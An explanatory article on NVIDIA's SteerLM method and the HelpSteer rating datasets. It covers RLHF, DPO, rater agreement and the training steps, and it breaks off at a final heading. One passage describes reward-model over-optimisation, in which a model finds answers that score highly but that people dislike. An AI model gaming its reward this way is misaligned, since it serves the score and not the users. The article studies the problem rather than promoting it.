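# Attribute-conditioned supervised fine-tuning: SteerLM and the HelpSteer ratings

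## What problem was attribute conditioning meant to solve?

Attribute-conditioned supervised fine-tuning trains a language model so that users can request particular qualities in an answer by adding numerical scores to the prompt. NVIDIA developed the method and published it in October 2023 as SteerLM. *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced NVIDIA's first set of rated answers, includes two replies from a SteerLM model to the question "What is gravity?" With the complexity score set low, the model described gravity as the force that pulls things together, keeps the planets in orbit and causes the tides. With the score set high, it wrote about objects with mass or energy and the curvature of spacetime. A separate score, verbosity, controls length, so a child can ask for a short, simple answer and a physics student for a long, expert one without either rewording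 the question.

The model receives the numbers as ordinary text. NVIDIA's model card for its 70-billion-parameter version shows a line between the question and the answer that names nine properties, called attributes, each followed by a whole number from 0 to 4. In the card's example, toxicity, humour and creativity are set to 0, while quality, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity are set to 4, so the line ends `complexity:4,verbosity:4`. Someone who wanted a short, simple answer would end the line with `complexity:0,verbosity:0` instead. During training, every answer the model saw came after a line like this describing that answer, so it has learned what kind of answer to write after a given question and line.

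### How human judgements get into a language model

A language model first learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large amount of text, mostly from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that this goal differs from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely. Their paper describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, using the method that SteerLM's developers set out to replace.

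The recipe begins with supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. People write good answers to sample prompts, and the model trains on them until it can reproduce them token by token. In symbols, with $x$ for the prompt and $y_t$ for the $t$-th token of the example answer, training minimises

$$-\sum_t \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

which is small when the model gives a high probability to each token that the human writer actually chose. OpenAI's labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, supplied much of this material, and the SFT set held about 13,000 training prompts.

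Writing good answers is slow work, and people often find it easier to compare answers than to compose them. So the next stage collects comparisons and uses them to train a reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt as human raters would. Ouyang and colleagues showed labellers between four and nine answers to the same prompt and asked for a ranking. They then trained a model to give each answer a single number $r$, such that

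$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}.$$

Under the Bradley-Terry model of preference, a reward gap of 1 between two answers means that a labeller should prefer the higher-scoring one about 73% of the time, and a gap of 2 means about 88%. Adding ten to every reward would not change these predictions, so a single reward has no meaning on its own, unlike a rating of "4 out of 4 for correctness".

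In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the SFT model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The usual algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced for simulated robots and video games. PPO alternates between collecting samples from the current model and optimising on them, and it limits the size of each update. Once the probability of an action has moved by more than a set fraction, say 20%, from its value when the samples were collected, moving it further in the rewarded direction no longer improves the training objective. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random controller gets 0 and the best run gets 1, PPO averaged 0.82 with the limit and −0.39 without it.

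That limit governs single steps. Many small steps can still carry a model a long way, so RLHF adds a penalty for distance from the starting point. In place of the raw reward, training maximises

$$r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y \mid x)},$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the model it started from, and $\beta$ sets how strict the penalty is. An answer that the new model gives ten times as readily as the old one loses about $2.3\beta$ of its reward. The average of the log ratio over the new model's answers is the KL divergence between the two models, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and hence the name KL penalty. It is there because a reward model is a learned approximation. Train against it for long enough and the language model finds answers that score well and that people would not like,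 a failure that Ouyang and colleagues call over-optimisation.

In May 2023, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, started from the penalised objective above and derived the model that maximises it for any given reward. They then solved that relation for the reward. The reward of an answer equals $\beta$ times the log ratio of its probabilities under the best model and the starting model, plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. The language model can therefore serve as its own reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on pairs, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with no separate reward model and no need to generate answers during training.

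### The complaints

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2023) raised three separate objections to RLHF in *SteerLM*, some stronger than others.

The most practical problem was the training setup. RLHF with PPO has to generate new answers from the current model throughout training and score each one, which Dong and colleagues say is slow because of memory bandwidth. Rafailov and colleagues also call RLHF "a complex and often unstable procedure" and list the several models it has to train. SteerLM needs only a fixed set of labelled answers and the same next-token loss as SFT. But DPO, which came out five months earlier, also avoids much of this complexity. Dong and colleagues mention it among several attempts to simplify RLHF and judge that these had made limited progress. So the complexity of RLHF alone is as good a reason to use DPO as to use SteerLM.

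DPO does not address the other two problems. RLHF reduces a rater's judgement to one number, which loses whether the rater preferred an answer because it was more accurate, funnier or just longer. Wang and colleagues worry most about length, since a model trained only on preferences can learn that long answers win and start padding. For InstructGPT, OpenAI's labellers gave overall quality scores from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for made-up facts, harmful advice and broken constraints, but the reward model learned from their rankings alone. Those rankings also included a trade-off, since Ouyang and colleagues report that they put helpfulness first when collecting training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in their final evaluations. One reward cannot represent both orders of priority, and users cannot tell from the model's answers which one it learned.

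The remaining complaint is that somebody makes these choices once, during training, and users cannot change them afterwards. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their procedure fits the model to the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)". Dong and colleagues give the example of a video game villain, who should be rude, whereas a customer-service assistant should not. An RLHF model has learned to give only high-reward answers, but in some settings the developer wants a low score on some attribute.

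Users can still steer an RLHF model to some extent by typing instructions such as "keep it short", and InstructGPT obeyed explicit constraints, such as a two-paragraph limit, more often than GPT-3 did. But RLHF lacks a numeric setting that an application's developer can fix in advance, separately from what the user types. Dong and colleagues concede that a malicious user could turn up SteerLM's toxicity setting, and they suggest letting users control only some of the attributes unless they can show a legitimate need for the rest.

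Plain SFT is simple to run, but it treats every training answer as something to imitate. Rafailov and colleagues give the example of a misconception that half the population believes. A good model should know about the misconception but should not assert it in half of its answers, and pure imitation cannot teach that difference. The usual remedy is to train only on the good answers, but this discards most of the raters' work, and the model never sees a bad answer identified as bad. RLHF does better here because a low reward pushes the model away from an answer. Abadal Lloret, Dhuliawala and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Aligning Language Models with Textual Feedback*, cite this as a common argument for reinforcement learning over SFT.

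Attribute conditioning was meant to get the same benefit from supervised training. Poor answers stay in the training data, with their low scores written in front of them. The model learns to produce a muddled answer after `coherence:0` and a clear one after `coherence:4`, so at run time the user asks for a clear answer with `coherence:4`.

### Where the idea came from

Training models on text with a label in front predates SteerLM. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) at Salesforce trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 gigabytes of text in which every sequence began with a control code, usually the name of its source. Given the opening words "A knife", the model wrote a scene with a giant weeping spider under the code Horror and described a satisfied customer under the code Reviews. The codes took almost no effort to collect, because they came from structure already in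 the data, such as web addresses and forum names. A review could also carry its star rating as a further code. This rating looks a lot like a SteerLM score, but it measures what a customer thought of the product rather than how well the review is written.

The idea of conditioning a model on a score for how well something was done came from reinforcement learning. In *Decision Transformer*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021) rewrote recorded games and robot movements as sequences of states and actions, with a number before each step giving the total reward still to come. They trained a GPT-style model to predict the actions. At test time they put in the total reward they wanted and subtracted rewards as the model earned them. In their toy example, the model had to find the shortest path through a graph, with a reward of −1 for each step until it reached the goal. Though trained only on random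 walks, it found optimal paths when given the highest possible total reward. Some stretches of the random walks were efficient, and the model could identify them from the reward totals.

Chen and colleagues also checked whether conditioning beats simply discarding bad data. They compared their model with plain imitation of all the recordings and of only the best 10%, 25% or 40%. Where recordings were plentiful, conditioning made no difference, with the conditioned model averaging 56.1 across a set of robot-control tasks and imitation of the top 10% averaging 56.7. On Atari games, with only 1% of the available recordings, the conditioned model beat every version of imitation on three games out of four. On Breakout, it scored 267.5, against 28.5 for imitation of the top 10%. Labelled bad examples seem to help mainly when good ones are scarce. That is encouraging for language models, since human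 ratings are expensive, but the analogy is loose because a game's score is exact and an essay's rating is an opinion.

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) brought the two lines together for text. The method samples continuations from a language model, scores them with a reward function, sorts them into five equal groups by score, and puts a token naming the group in front of each. The model trains on all five groups with the ordinary next-token loss plus a KL penalty that keeps it near the original model. It then generates new text with the top group's token in front, the new text is added to the pool, and the cycle repeats. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic continuations, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic text in 25 tries for 52% of prompts. PPO cut that to 4.4% and Quark to 3.5%, with slightly more fluent output than PPO's. This was evidence, on a narrow task with a small model,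 that conditioning on a score could match reinforcement learning.

Quark used one reward at a time and always conditioned on the top group at test time, so its users had nothing to adjust. Earlier dialogue researchers had conditioned on attributes a user might want to vary, such as emotion or a speaker's hobbies, but Dong and colleagues note that they did so only in narrow tasks and with a single attribute. SteerLM conditions on several human-rated attributes at once, in open-ended conversation, and lets the user choose the settings. It also drops the KL penalty and trains mostly on existing answers, which a model trained on human ratings has scored beforehand.

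*Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) extends attribute conditioning to pretraining, with 844 features that a user can switch on or off for each stretch of text. The reason for doing this also applies to SteerLM. Without labels, a model has to infer from the context what kind of text it is continuing, so whoever wrote the context controls what it infers.

### Two claims to test

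Dong and colleagues first claim that human and automatic judges prefer SteerLM's answers to those of many strong models trained with RLHF, although SteerLM is much easier to train. This is hard to test because two models can differ in the pretrained model they started from and the human data they learned from, as well as in the training method. A win for SteerLM over an RLHF model is evidence for the method only to the extent that the pretrained models and human data were the same.

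The claim about control is that users can set the attributes at run time and get what they asked for. The two gravity answers illustrate this, but they respond to a single question and were picked by the people who built the system. Testing the claim requires many prompts and an independent measure of each attribute, including those the user did not change. If answers double in length whenever a user raises complexity, the user cannot control complexity separately from length, even if the answers do become more expert.

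## What do the five ratings measure, and how reliable are they?

A SteerLM model learns what `complexity:4` means from answers with that score, and the scores trace back to people who rated answers from 0 to 4. If those people understood complexity differently from a user, or could not agree on what it meant, the training method cannot correct the problem. The rating guidelines and the agreement between raters therefore limit how well the controls work.

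### The five scales

For HelpSteer, Wang and colleagues gave raters a written description of all five points on each scale. These are the descriptions of the lowest and highest points.

| Attribute | What it covers | A score of 0 | A score of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How useful the answer is overall | Misses the essence of what the user wanted | Extremely helpful and fully in the spirit of the request |
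| Correctness | Accuracy, and whether the answer covers everything the prompt asked for | Wholly wrong or made up, or no attempt at the task | Completely accurate, with no necessary detail missing |
| Coherence | Clarity and self-consistency, without repetition | Incomprehensible | Perfectly clear and consistent throughout |
| Complexity | How sophisticated the language is | Children could understand it | An expert in the field could have written it |
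| Verbosity | Length, given what the prompt calls for | As concise as it can be | Particularly long, wordy or detailed |

Higher ratings are better for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and a developer will want all three at 4 except in a few special cases. The right level of complexity and verbosity depends on the reader, so these are the two attributes a user would mostly want to adjust.

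One worked example in the guidelines asks for a two-sentence summary of a passage about blue light. One sample answer copies the passage's opening sentence. Nothing in it is false, but it gets only 1 for correctness, because that rating also covers whether the answer does the task. It gets 0 for helpfulness and 4 for coherence.

The other two sample answers, whose labels raters were supposed to learn from, both get 4 for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, and 2 for verbosity. They differ only in complexity, with one rated 3 and the other 2. The answer rated 3 mentions eye damage and attributes screens' high emissions to liquid crystal displays. The answer rated 2 mentions short wavelengths, natural and artificial sources, and the danger of prolonged exposure. It is unclear why the first would be a full point harder to read, though the phrase "liquid crystal displays" may explain the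 rating. The second answer gets full marks for correctness even though its warning about prolonged exposure appears nowhere in the passage.

Complexity is defined in two ways. In the body of their paper, Wang and colleagues describe it as intellectual depth, meaning whether writing the answer takes expertise, but the raters' instructions describe it as vocabulary and sentence structure. The scale mixes the two. Scores of 0, 1 and 2 are mostly about who could understand the answer, while 3 and 4 are mostly about who could have written it, so it is unclear how to rate plain prose by an expert. One example in the later HelpSteer2 guidelines (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) is a list of 19 eczema remedies. Many items are as plain as "Take an oatmeal bath", but the list gets 4 for complexity, presumably because it also names drugs such as pramoxine hydrochloride. A rival answer that blames eczema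 on a tainted soul gets 0 for correctness but 3 for coherence, because coherence measures the writing, regardless of whether the content is true.

Raters judge verbosity relative to the prompt, not by word count. In another HelpSteer2 example, the prompt gives a paragraph about a song and asks whether it contains religious comments. The answer "No" gets 0 for verbosity, while an eight-word sentence with the same answer gets 2, which the scale calls average length. Both of the good blue-light summaries also got 2, and one of them is 39 words long. NVIDIA's *Announcing HelpSteer* (2023) prints a 107-word reply about the world's hottest chili that also got 2. A user who sets `verbosity:2` is therefore asking for an ordinary length for that question, which could be one line or a long paragraph. It is also the closest rating on the scale to the right length.

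### What Open Assistant's labels left out

Dong and colleagues had trained the first SteerLM models on labels collected by others, mostly from Open Assistant. Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenAssistant Conversations* that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and rated them on five-point scales for quality, creativity, humour, politeness and harmlessness. Humour included sarcasm and wordplay. Creativity, for a reply, meant an unusual approach to the problem. Quality meant how well the message followed the project's guidelines, with factual accuracy and helpfulness first. The guidelines also covered manners, layout, jargon and not overloading the reader, so a low quality score could mean a factual error or a rambling paragraph.

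Wang and colleagues report that SteerLM models trained on Open Assistant gave mostly helpful answers, but some were inaccurate, incoherent, too simple or too long. The models also did poorly at summarising, rewriting, classifying, extracting facts and answering questions from a supplied text, probably because volunteers were less keen on tasks with long documents attached. The creativity and humour labels were only weakly related to quality, with correlations of 0.34 and −0.10 on a scale where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship and 0 is none. The average humour score was 0.72 out of 4.

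NVIDIA meant HelpSteer's attributes to fill those gaps and used them alongside the older labels, so the 70-billion-parameter model takes nine attributes. Quality, toxicity, humour and creativity come from Open Assistant.

### How NVIDIA collected the ratings

HelpSteer began with 10,459 single-turn prompts, about half written by the data-labelling company Scale AI and the rest generated from templates. NVIDIA gave extra weight to the five kinds of task that the earlier models had done badly, so the prompts were long, averaging nearly 2,500 characters. An in-house model with 43 billion parameters generated four answers to each prompt, with enough randomness in the sampling to make them differ.

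About 200 raters in the United States, contracted through Scale AI, then scored the answers. Each rater had to pass an English assessment, complete a training course, and then take a test on 35 sample answers. Scale AI had at least two people review every set of scores, and NVIDIA made its own checks, leaving 37,120 rated answers of a possible 41,836.

The raters scored each answer on its own. Wang and colleagues argue that this scales better than comparison, because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of answers. Four answers, for example, need four ratings but six pairwise comparisons. The argument somewhat overstates the advantage, since InstructGPT's labellers ranked up to nine answers at once, and one ranking gives the order of every pair.

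Only one person scored each HelpSteer answer, which is a more serious weakness. With a single rater there is nothing to compare a score with, so HelpSteer has no agreement figure at all. NVIDIA changed this for HelpSteer2, and changed much else too:

| | HelpSteer (2023) | HelpSteer2 (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Half written by Scale AI, half from templates | Over 95% from ShareGPT, where ChatGPT users share their conversations |
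| Answers per prompt | 4 | 2 |
| Who wrote the answers | One 43-billion-parameter model | Several NVIDIA models (86%), Mixtral (8%), people (6%) |
| Raters per answer | 1 | At least 3 |
| Raters in total | About 200 | About 1,000 |
| Rated answers | 37,120 | 21,362 |
| Average answer length | 497 characters | 1,493 characters |

Wang and colleagues sorted candidate prompts for HelpSteer2 into about 1,000 topics and sampled evenly from them to keep the final 10,681 varied, giving extra weight to the most demanding prompts. About 29% were multi-turn conversations. The two answers to each prompt came from different sources. SteerLM models wrote some of the answers, using randomly chosen attribute scores to vary the style.

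Each rater scored both answers to a prompt one after the other, so that a clearly better answer would get a clearly better score. If the first three raters differed by more than 2 points on helpfulness, Scale AI brought in two more, which led to an average of 3.41 raters per answer. The guidelines also gained tick-boxes for specific faults, such as missing information or contradictions, and rules for awkward cases. For example, a model that declines a question because it has no internet access should score higher than one that makes up an answer.

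Filtering then removed about half of all the annotations. Where five people had rated an answer, only the ratings from the three who agreed most closely were kept. Scale AI discarded the work of raters whom it did not trust or who regularly disagreed with others. Finally, NVIDIA removed every prompt where the remaining raters still differed by more than 2 points on the helpfulness of either answer, which eliminated about 10% of the samples.

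### How far the raters agree

The standard way to measure agreement between two raters is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce. Two careless raters who both hand out mostly 4s will match often without reading anything. Wang and colleagues use the quadratic weighted version,

$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j}(i-j)^2\,E_{ij}},$$

where $O_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one rater gave $i$ and the other gave $j$. $E_{ij}$ is the share expected if both raters kept their usual mix of scores but dealt them out at random. Perfect agreement gives 1, and chance-level agreement gives 0. The squared term makes a gap between 0 and 4 count sixteen times as much as a gap of one point, which suits scores that have an order.

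The HelpSteer2 figures at three stages, with the attributes ordered by how well raters agreed at the start, were:

| Attribute | Initial collection | After improvements | After the final cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 |

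In the final ratings, raters agree well on helpfulness and correctness but much less on complexity and verbosity, the two attributes a user would most want to adjust. Agreement on coherence is as low as on complexity.

Kappa depends partly on how spread out the scores are. If two raters have the same average and the same standard deviation $\sigma$, the denominator of the fraction is $2\sigma^2$, so kappa falls when scores bunch together, even if the raters are no further apart in points. The HelpSteer2 answers were nearly all coherent, averaging 3.64 out of 4 with a standard deviation of 0.65, while helpfulness had a standard deviation of 1.27. These figures imply that the typical gap between two raters was somewhat under one point on each of the five attributes. Raters were about as far apart on helpfulness as on complexity, but helpfulness varied far more from answer to answer. Low kappa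 still matters for training, because the model has to learn real differences between answers that are small relative to the gap between raters. HelpSteer2 cancels some of this noise by combining three raters' scores, which HelpSteer does not do.

The rise in agreement from left to right has two causes. Between the first and second columns, NVIDIA and Scale AI settled unclear points in the guidelines, such as whether coherence should take earlier turns into account, and this probably made raters more consistent. In the same stage, they also began keeping only the three closest ratings out of as many as five. If five people score an answer 0, 1, 3, 3 and 4, the record shows only 3, 3 and 4, which looks like near-consensus. This selection would make even random scores seem to agree somewhat.

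The last column is the result of filtering alone, since nobody rated anything again. The cut looked only at helpfulness, and agreement on helpfulness rose by 0.085, while complexity and verbosity gained about 0.01 each. The effect of filtering is even clearer in the comparison labels that NVIDIA collected alongside the HelpSteer2 ratings. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) reports a kappa of 0.489 for the raw labels, 0.843 after keeping the three most similar labels and dropping pairs where those still differed widely, and 0.878 after also dropping pairs with no clear winner. So 0.791 for helpfulness is a fair description of the data that NVIDIA released, but not of how well two new raters would agree on a new answer. The 0.465 from the start of collection is probably a better guide to that, if a slightly pessimistic one.

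### Careless raters or different tastes?

Filtering makes sense if disagreement is mostly error. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), a team that included several of HelpSteer2's makers, tested this in *Diverging Preferences* using the individual HelpSteer2 ratings, including those NVIDIA had filtered out. For each pair of answers, they treated the difference between a rater's two helpfulness scores as that rater's preference. Agreement on these preferences was low (kappa = 0.389). Raters disagreed about which answer was better in 24% of pairs, not counting cases where every preference was slight. In 15% of all pairs, different raters strongly preferred opposite answers.

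The researchers then labelled the causes of a sample of these conflicts, allowing several causes per pair. Verbosity played a part in 44% of the HelpSteer2 conflicts, formatting in 32%, an ambiguous prompt in 22%, matters of taste in 22% and complexity in 10%. Errors in an answer, which one rater might miss or take less seriously, played a part in 24%. The labels are also a matter of judgement, and when three of the researchers labelled the same examples, their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.58. Still, most of the conflicts seem to come from people wanting different things. Wang and colleagues partly expected this, and chose the 2-point threshold as a compromise because they recognised that some differences between raters are subjective.

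This finding supports attribute conditioning, since people need a verbosity setting if they disagree about how long an answer should be. But it also reveals a weakness in the ratings, because the filter removes the prompts where that disagreement was sharpest. People broadly agree on how helpful the remaining answers are, and much of the variety in taste is gone.

Even so, the filtered data trained far better reward models. Wang and colleagues trained the same 70-billion-parameter base model separately on each dataset and tested the results on RewardBench, which checks whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. The model trained on HelpSteer was right 66.1% of the time, the one trained on Open Assistant 79.1%, and the one trained on HelpSteer2 88.8%, where random guessing would get 50%. Rater agreement doesn't explain the whole gap, because HelpSteer2 also had better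 answers, more varied prompts and more raters, and NVIDIA searched for the attribute weights that did best on the benchmark. But the HelpSteer model's lower score than the one trained on Open Assistant, a volunteer project, suggests that HelpSteer's careful vetting of raters did not make up for having only one per answer.

### Five ratings or fewer?

Helpfulness is an overall verdict, and the other four attributes are supposed to explain it. Their correlations with helpfulness in the two datasets were:

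| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| Coherence | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Complexity | 0.24 | 0.18 |
| Verbosity | 0.26 | 0.06 |

Wang and colleagues also ran a regression on the HelpSteer data to predict helpfulness from the other four ratings. Together, the four explained 73.0% of the variance in helpfulness, and each was a statistically significant predictor. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that the four attributes comprehensively account for what makes an answer helpful.

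The correlations suggest that correctness explains nearly all of the variance in helpfulness that the four attributes explain together. Its correlation with helpfulness is 0.8525, which squares to 72.7% of the variance, so coherence, complexity and verbosity together add about 0.3 percentage points. With 37,120 answers, even a tiny effect will pass a significance test. In HelpSteer2, correctness alone explains about 89% of the variance in helpfulness.

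It is not clear why helpfulness and correctness are so closely correlated. People may mostly want answers to be correct. Wang and colleagues suggest that once nearly every answer is coherent, accuracy is what separates good from bad. But the definitions also overlap, since an answer that skips part of the task loses marks on both scales. The same person also gives both scores, so one overall impression could easily determine both. In NVIDIA's chili example, a short reply correctly names the Carolina Reaper and calls it a type of chili, but gets 1 for both correctness and helpfulness. A longer reply makes the same two points, adds some background, and gets 4 for both. By the written scale, the short reply should have scored higher on correctness, so the rater may have been marking how satisfying it was. One would also expect some of the increase in correlation from 0.85 to 0.94 to come from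 combining three raters and filtering out conflicts, because noise in either score lowers a correlation.

The verbosity figures have a similar problem. Wang and colleagues interpret the fall in correlation from 0.26 to 0.06 as a sign that raters were less influenced by length, which would help a reward model avoid learning that longer is better. They may be right, but the correlation would also be near zero if some raters liked long answers and others liked short ones, and Zhang and colleagues found that length was behind 44% of the conflicts they examined. The same could happen if raters marked answers down for being either too long or too short for the question, because a correlation only measures straight-line trends.

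The five ratings probably amount to about three. Helpfulness and correctness are close to one score, coherence varies little among modern answers, and complexity and verbosity are noisy measures of style. Because helpfulness and correctness overlap so much, the training data contains few answers that are accurate but useless, or helpful but wrong. If a user asks for `correctness:4` and `helpfulness:0`, the model was trained on hardly any examples of that combination. Wang and colleagues list this among HelpSteer2's limitations, warning that a model may do well on common combinations of scores and badly on others.

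### Whose judgement the scores record

All the raters for both datasets lived in the United States, and all the ratings are for English text. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the HelpSteer scores probably reflect what Americans find helpful and that the data are unlikely to improve answers in other languages. This is a bigger problem for verbosity than for factual correctness, because raters score verbosity against what they expect from an answer, and expectations about length and directness vary between cultures. The complexity scale also uses American elementary, middle and high school levels to define its middle points. HelpSteer2 left out prompts that needed programming skill because the raters did not have it, so its correctness scores include no human judgement about code.

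Open Assistant has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Its volunteers covered 35 languages, mostly English and Spanish, but they were an unusual group. Kilcher and colleagues surveyed 270 of them and found that 89.1% identified as male and the median age was 26. A small number of contributors did much of the work. A SteerLM model trained on both datasets learns what counts as humorous largely from the ratings of young men who follow open-source AI projects, and what counts as verbose from the ratings of American contractors.

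NVIDIA later recruited annotators much more widely. More than 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions worked on the data released with *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), and about a fifth of the samples are in languages other than English. But those people chose between pairs of answers instead of scoring them on the five attributes.

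## How does SteerLM turn ratings into a model that follows them?

In SteerLM, one model learns to predict human ratings and then scores a much larger collection of answers. A separate chat model learns to write answers conditioned on those scores. An optional last step repeats the scoring and training on the chat model's own answers. Dong and colleagues trained both models from the same 43-billion-parameter base, using the next-token loss of ordinary SFT.

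### Step 1: train a model to predict the ratings

Open Assistant has 13 labels for each answer, stored as numbers between 0 and 1. Dong and colleagues kept seven of them: quality, toxicity, violence, helpfulness, creativity, humour and inappropriateness. They dropped labels such as hate speech and personal information because developers would always want those off. They then turned each label into a whole number from 0 to 9 and wrote the seven numbers as a line of text. Their own example is

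`quality:6,toxicity:0,humor:9,creativity:0,violence:0,helpfulness:5,not_appropriate:0`

To follow one example through the pipeline, suppose these scores belong to a volunteer's reply to a request for a joke about cats. The attribute prediction model takes the request and the joke as input and learns to produce the line of scores. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APM}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)\sim D}\sum_t \log P_\theta(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t}).$$

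$D$ is the Open Assistant data, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. For each example, $x$ is the request, $y$ is the answer, $v$ is the score line, $v_t$ is the $t$-th token of that line, and $v_{<t}$ is the part before that token. $P_\theta$ is the probability that the prediction model, with weights $\theta$, gives to a token. This is the usual SFT loss, except that the answer is part of the input and the scores are the output.

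The attribute names always come in the same order, so the model soon has only the digits left to learn. If it gives the 9 after `humor:` a probability of 0.5, that digit adds 0.69 to the loss, and at 0.05 it adds 3.0. The loss depends only on the probability of the correct digit, so it is the same whether the model puts the rest of its probability on 8 or on 0, even though 8 is nearly right.

### Step 2: use it to score other answers

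The prediction model now reads prompts and answers and writes a score line for each, choosing the most probable token at every position:

$$\hat v_t = \arg\max_{v_t} P_\theta(v_t \mid x, y, v_{<t}).$$

Nothing is learned in this step. It produces a new dataset, $D'$, in which every answer has predicted scores.

About seven in eight of the conversations in $D'$ have no human scores on these attributes, only scores from the prediction model. Dong and colleagues used 48,800 conversations from Open Assistant and 348,600 from HH-RLHF, a set of dialogues from Anthropic in which people chose which of two replies they preferred but gave no scores. They added 910 questions about the model's identity, such as "Who created you?"

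The prediction model also rescores the Open Assistant answers, which already have human scores. The cat joke might go from `humor:9` to `humor:7` if volunteers usually gave about 7 to jokes like it. Dong and colleagues expected this to help because crowd ratings are noisy. Some volunteers misread the instructions or lack the expertise to judge an answer, and some give full marks more readily than others. The model's input contains the text but not the rater's identity, so it cannot reproduce one person's strictness and instead predicts a typical score for that kind of answer. Two equally good answers should therefore get similar predicted scores, even if a harsh volunteer rated one and a generous volunteer rated the other. In the 2023 tests, switching from human to predicted labels was among the changes that helped most.

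This only removes errors that differ from one rater to another. If most volunteers overrate long answers, the prediction model learns to overrate them too. It also cannot look anything up, so it may give a confident falsehood the score that confident, accurate answers usually get. Because the model rescores the same Open Assistant answers it trained on, it could also return ratings it had memorised, noise included. Dong and colleagues chose the version with the lowest loss on held-out answers, which should limit memorisation.

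### Step 3: train the chat model on the scores

In attribute-conditioned SFT, the scores move to the input and the answer becomes the output:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACSFT}_1} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,v,y)\sim D'}\sum_t \log P_\phi(y_t \mid v, x, y_{<t}).$$

Here $v$ is the predicted score line, $y_t$ is the $t$-th token of the answer, $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before it, and $\phi$ stands for the weights of the chat model. Without $v$, this would be plain SFT.

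Each training example is one long text, in which special markers show where the system prompt, the user's turn, the assistant's turn and the score line begin. The two models get the same pieces in a different order:

| Model | Order of the text | Part the loss counts |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute prediction model | System prompt, request, answer, scores | Scores |
| Chat model | System prompt, request, scores, answer | Answer |

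The walkthrough NVIDIA published with its SteerLM announcement uses a single script to write the same records as both "text-to-value" and "value-to-text" data. For the cat joke, the chat model reads the request, then the line containing `humor:7`, and learns to write the joke. In a longer conversation, each answer comes directly after its own score line. Castillo and colleagues trained a SteerLM-style baseline in 2026 that puts the list of attributes before the question instead.

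The system prompt in NVIDIA's template describes an assistant that gives "helpful, detailed, and polite answers". This prompt stays the same when a developer sets `verbosity:0` or raises toxicity, so the model has to follow the scores even though they contradict the prompt.

### Why poor answers can stay in

A muddled answer follows a line that begins with, say, `quality:1`, so training makes the answer more likely given that score. A user who sets quality to 9 samples from a different distribution. The model can still learn things from the muddled answer, such as facts about the subject or what a funny but unhelpful reply looks like.

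Dong and colleagues contrast this with Guanaco, a 65-billion-parameter model also fine-tuned on Open Assistant. When volunteers had written several replies at the same point in a conversation, Guanaco's developers kept only the top-rated one, while SteerLM's developers kept them all.

The separation is imperfect, though, because the same weights produce the answers for every score. Training on poor answers can therefore affect the good ones, and a poor answer with a wrongly high score does as much damage as in plain SFT. Dong and colleagues found some evidence of this. With the raw human labels, a model trained on only the 3,400 answers with the top quality score did slightly better than one trained on all of Open Assistant. Dropping the poor answers should not have helped if the score line had fully protected the model from them.

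### Step 4: train again on the model's own answers

SteerLM's first three steps use only answers written by people or other models, whereas in RLHF a model learns from its own answers. Step 4 adds one round of sampling from the model being trained.

Dong and colleagues listed every combination of scores that occurred in the training data and kept those with a quality of 9. For prompts from the training data, they picked from these combinations at random with equal probability and had the chat model generate several answers. The model chose each token from the 50 most probable, which made the answers vary. For the cat joke, one draw might combine `quality:9` with `humor:0` and another with `humor:9`.

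The prediction model then scored each new answer. These scores, written $v''$, replaced the ones that Dong and colleagues had requested, and the chat model trained on the result:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ACSFT}_2} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,v'',y')\sim D'''}\sum_t \log P_\phi(y'_t \mid v'', x, y'_{<t}).$$

$y'$ is the answer the model generated, and $D'''$ is the set of prompts, generated answers and new scores. Relabelling prevents a weak answer from entering training with a high score. If the model was asked for a joke of quality 9 and wrote one that scored 5, the joke goes into training as an example of quality 5. The model learns what its own answers at each level look like, but the loss doesn't reward it for reaching a 9.

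The gain was only about half a percentage point on Dong and colleagues' main test. Abadal Lloret and colleagues, who built their own version of SteerLM to compare it with another method, describe this step as optional and the main training as one huge round of SFT on existing datasets. Quark, by contrast, repeatedly sampled from the model being trained.

### What the user sets

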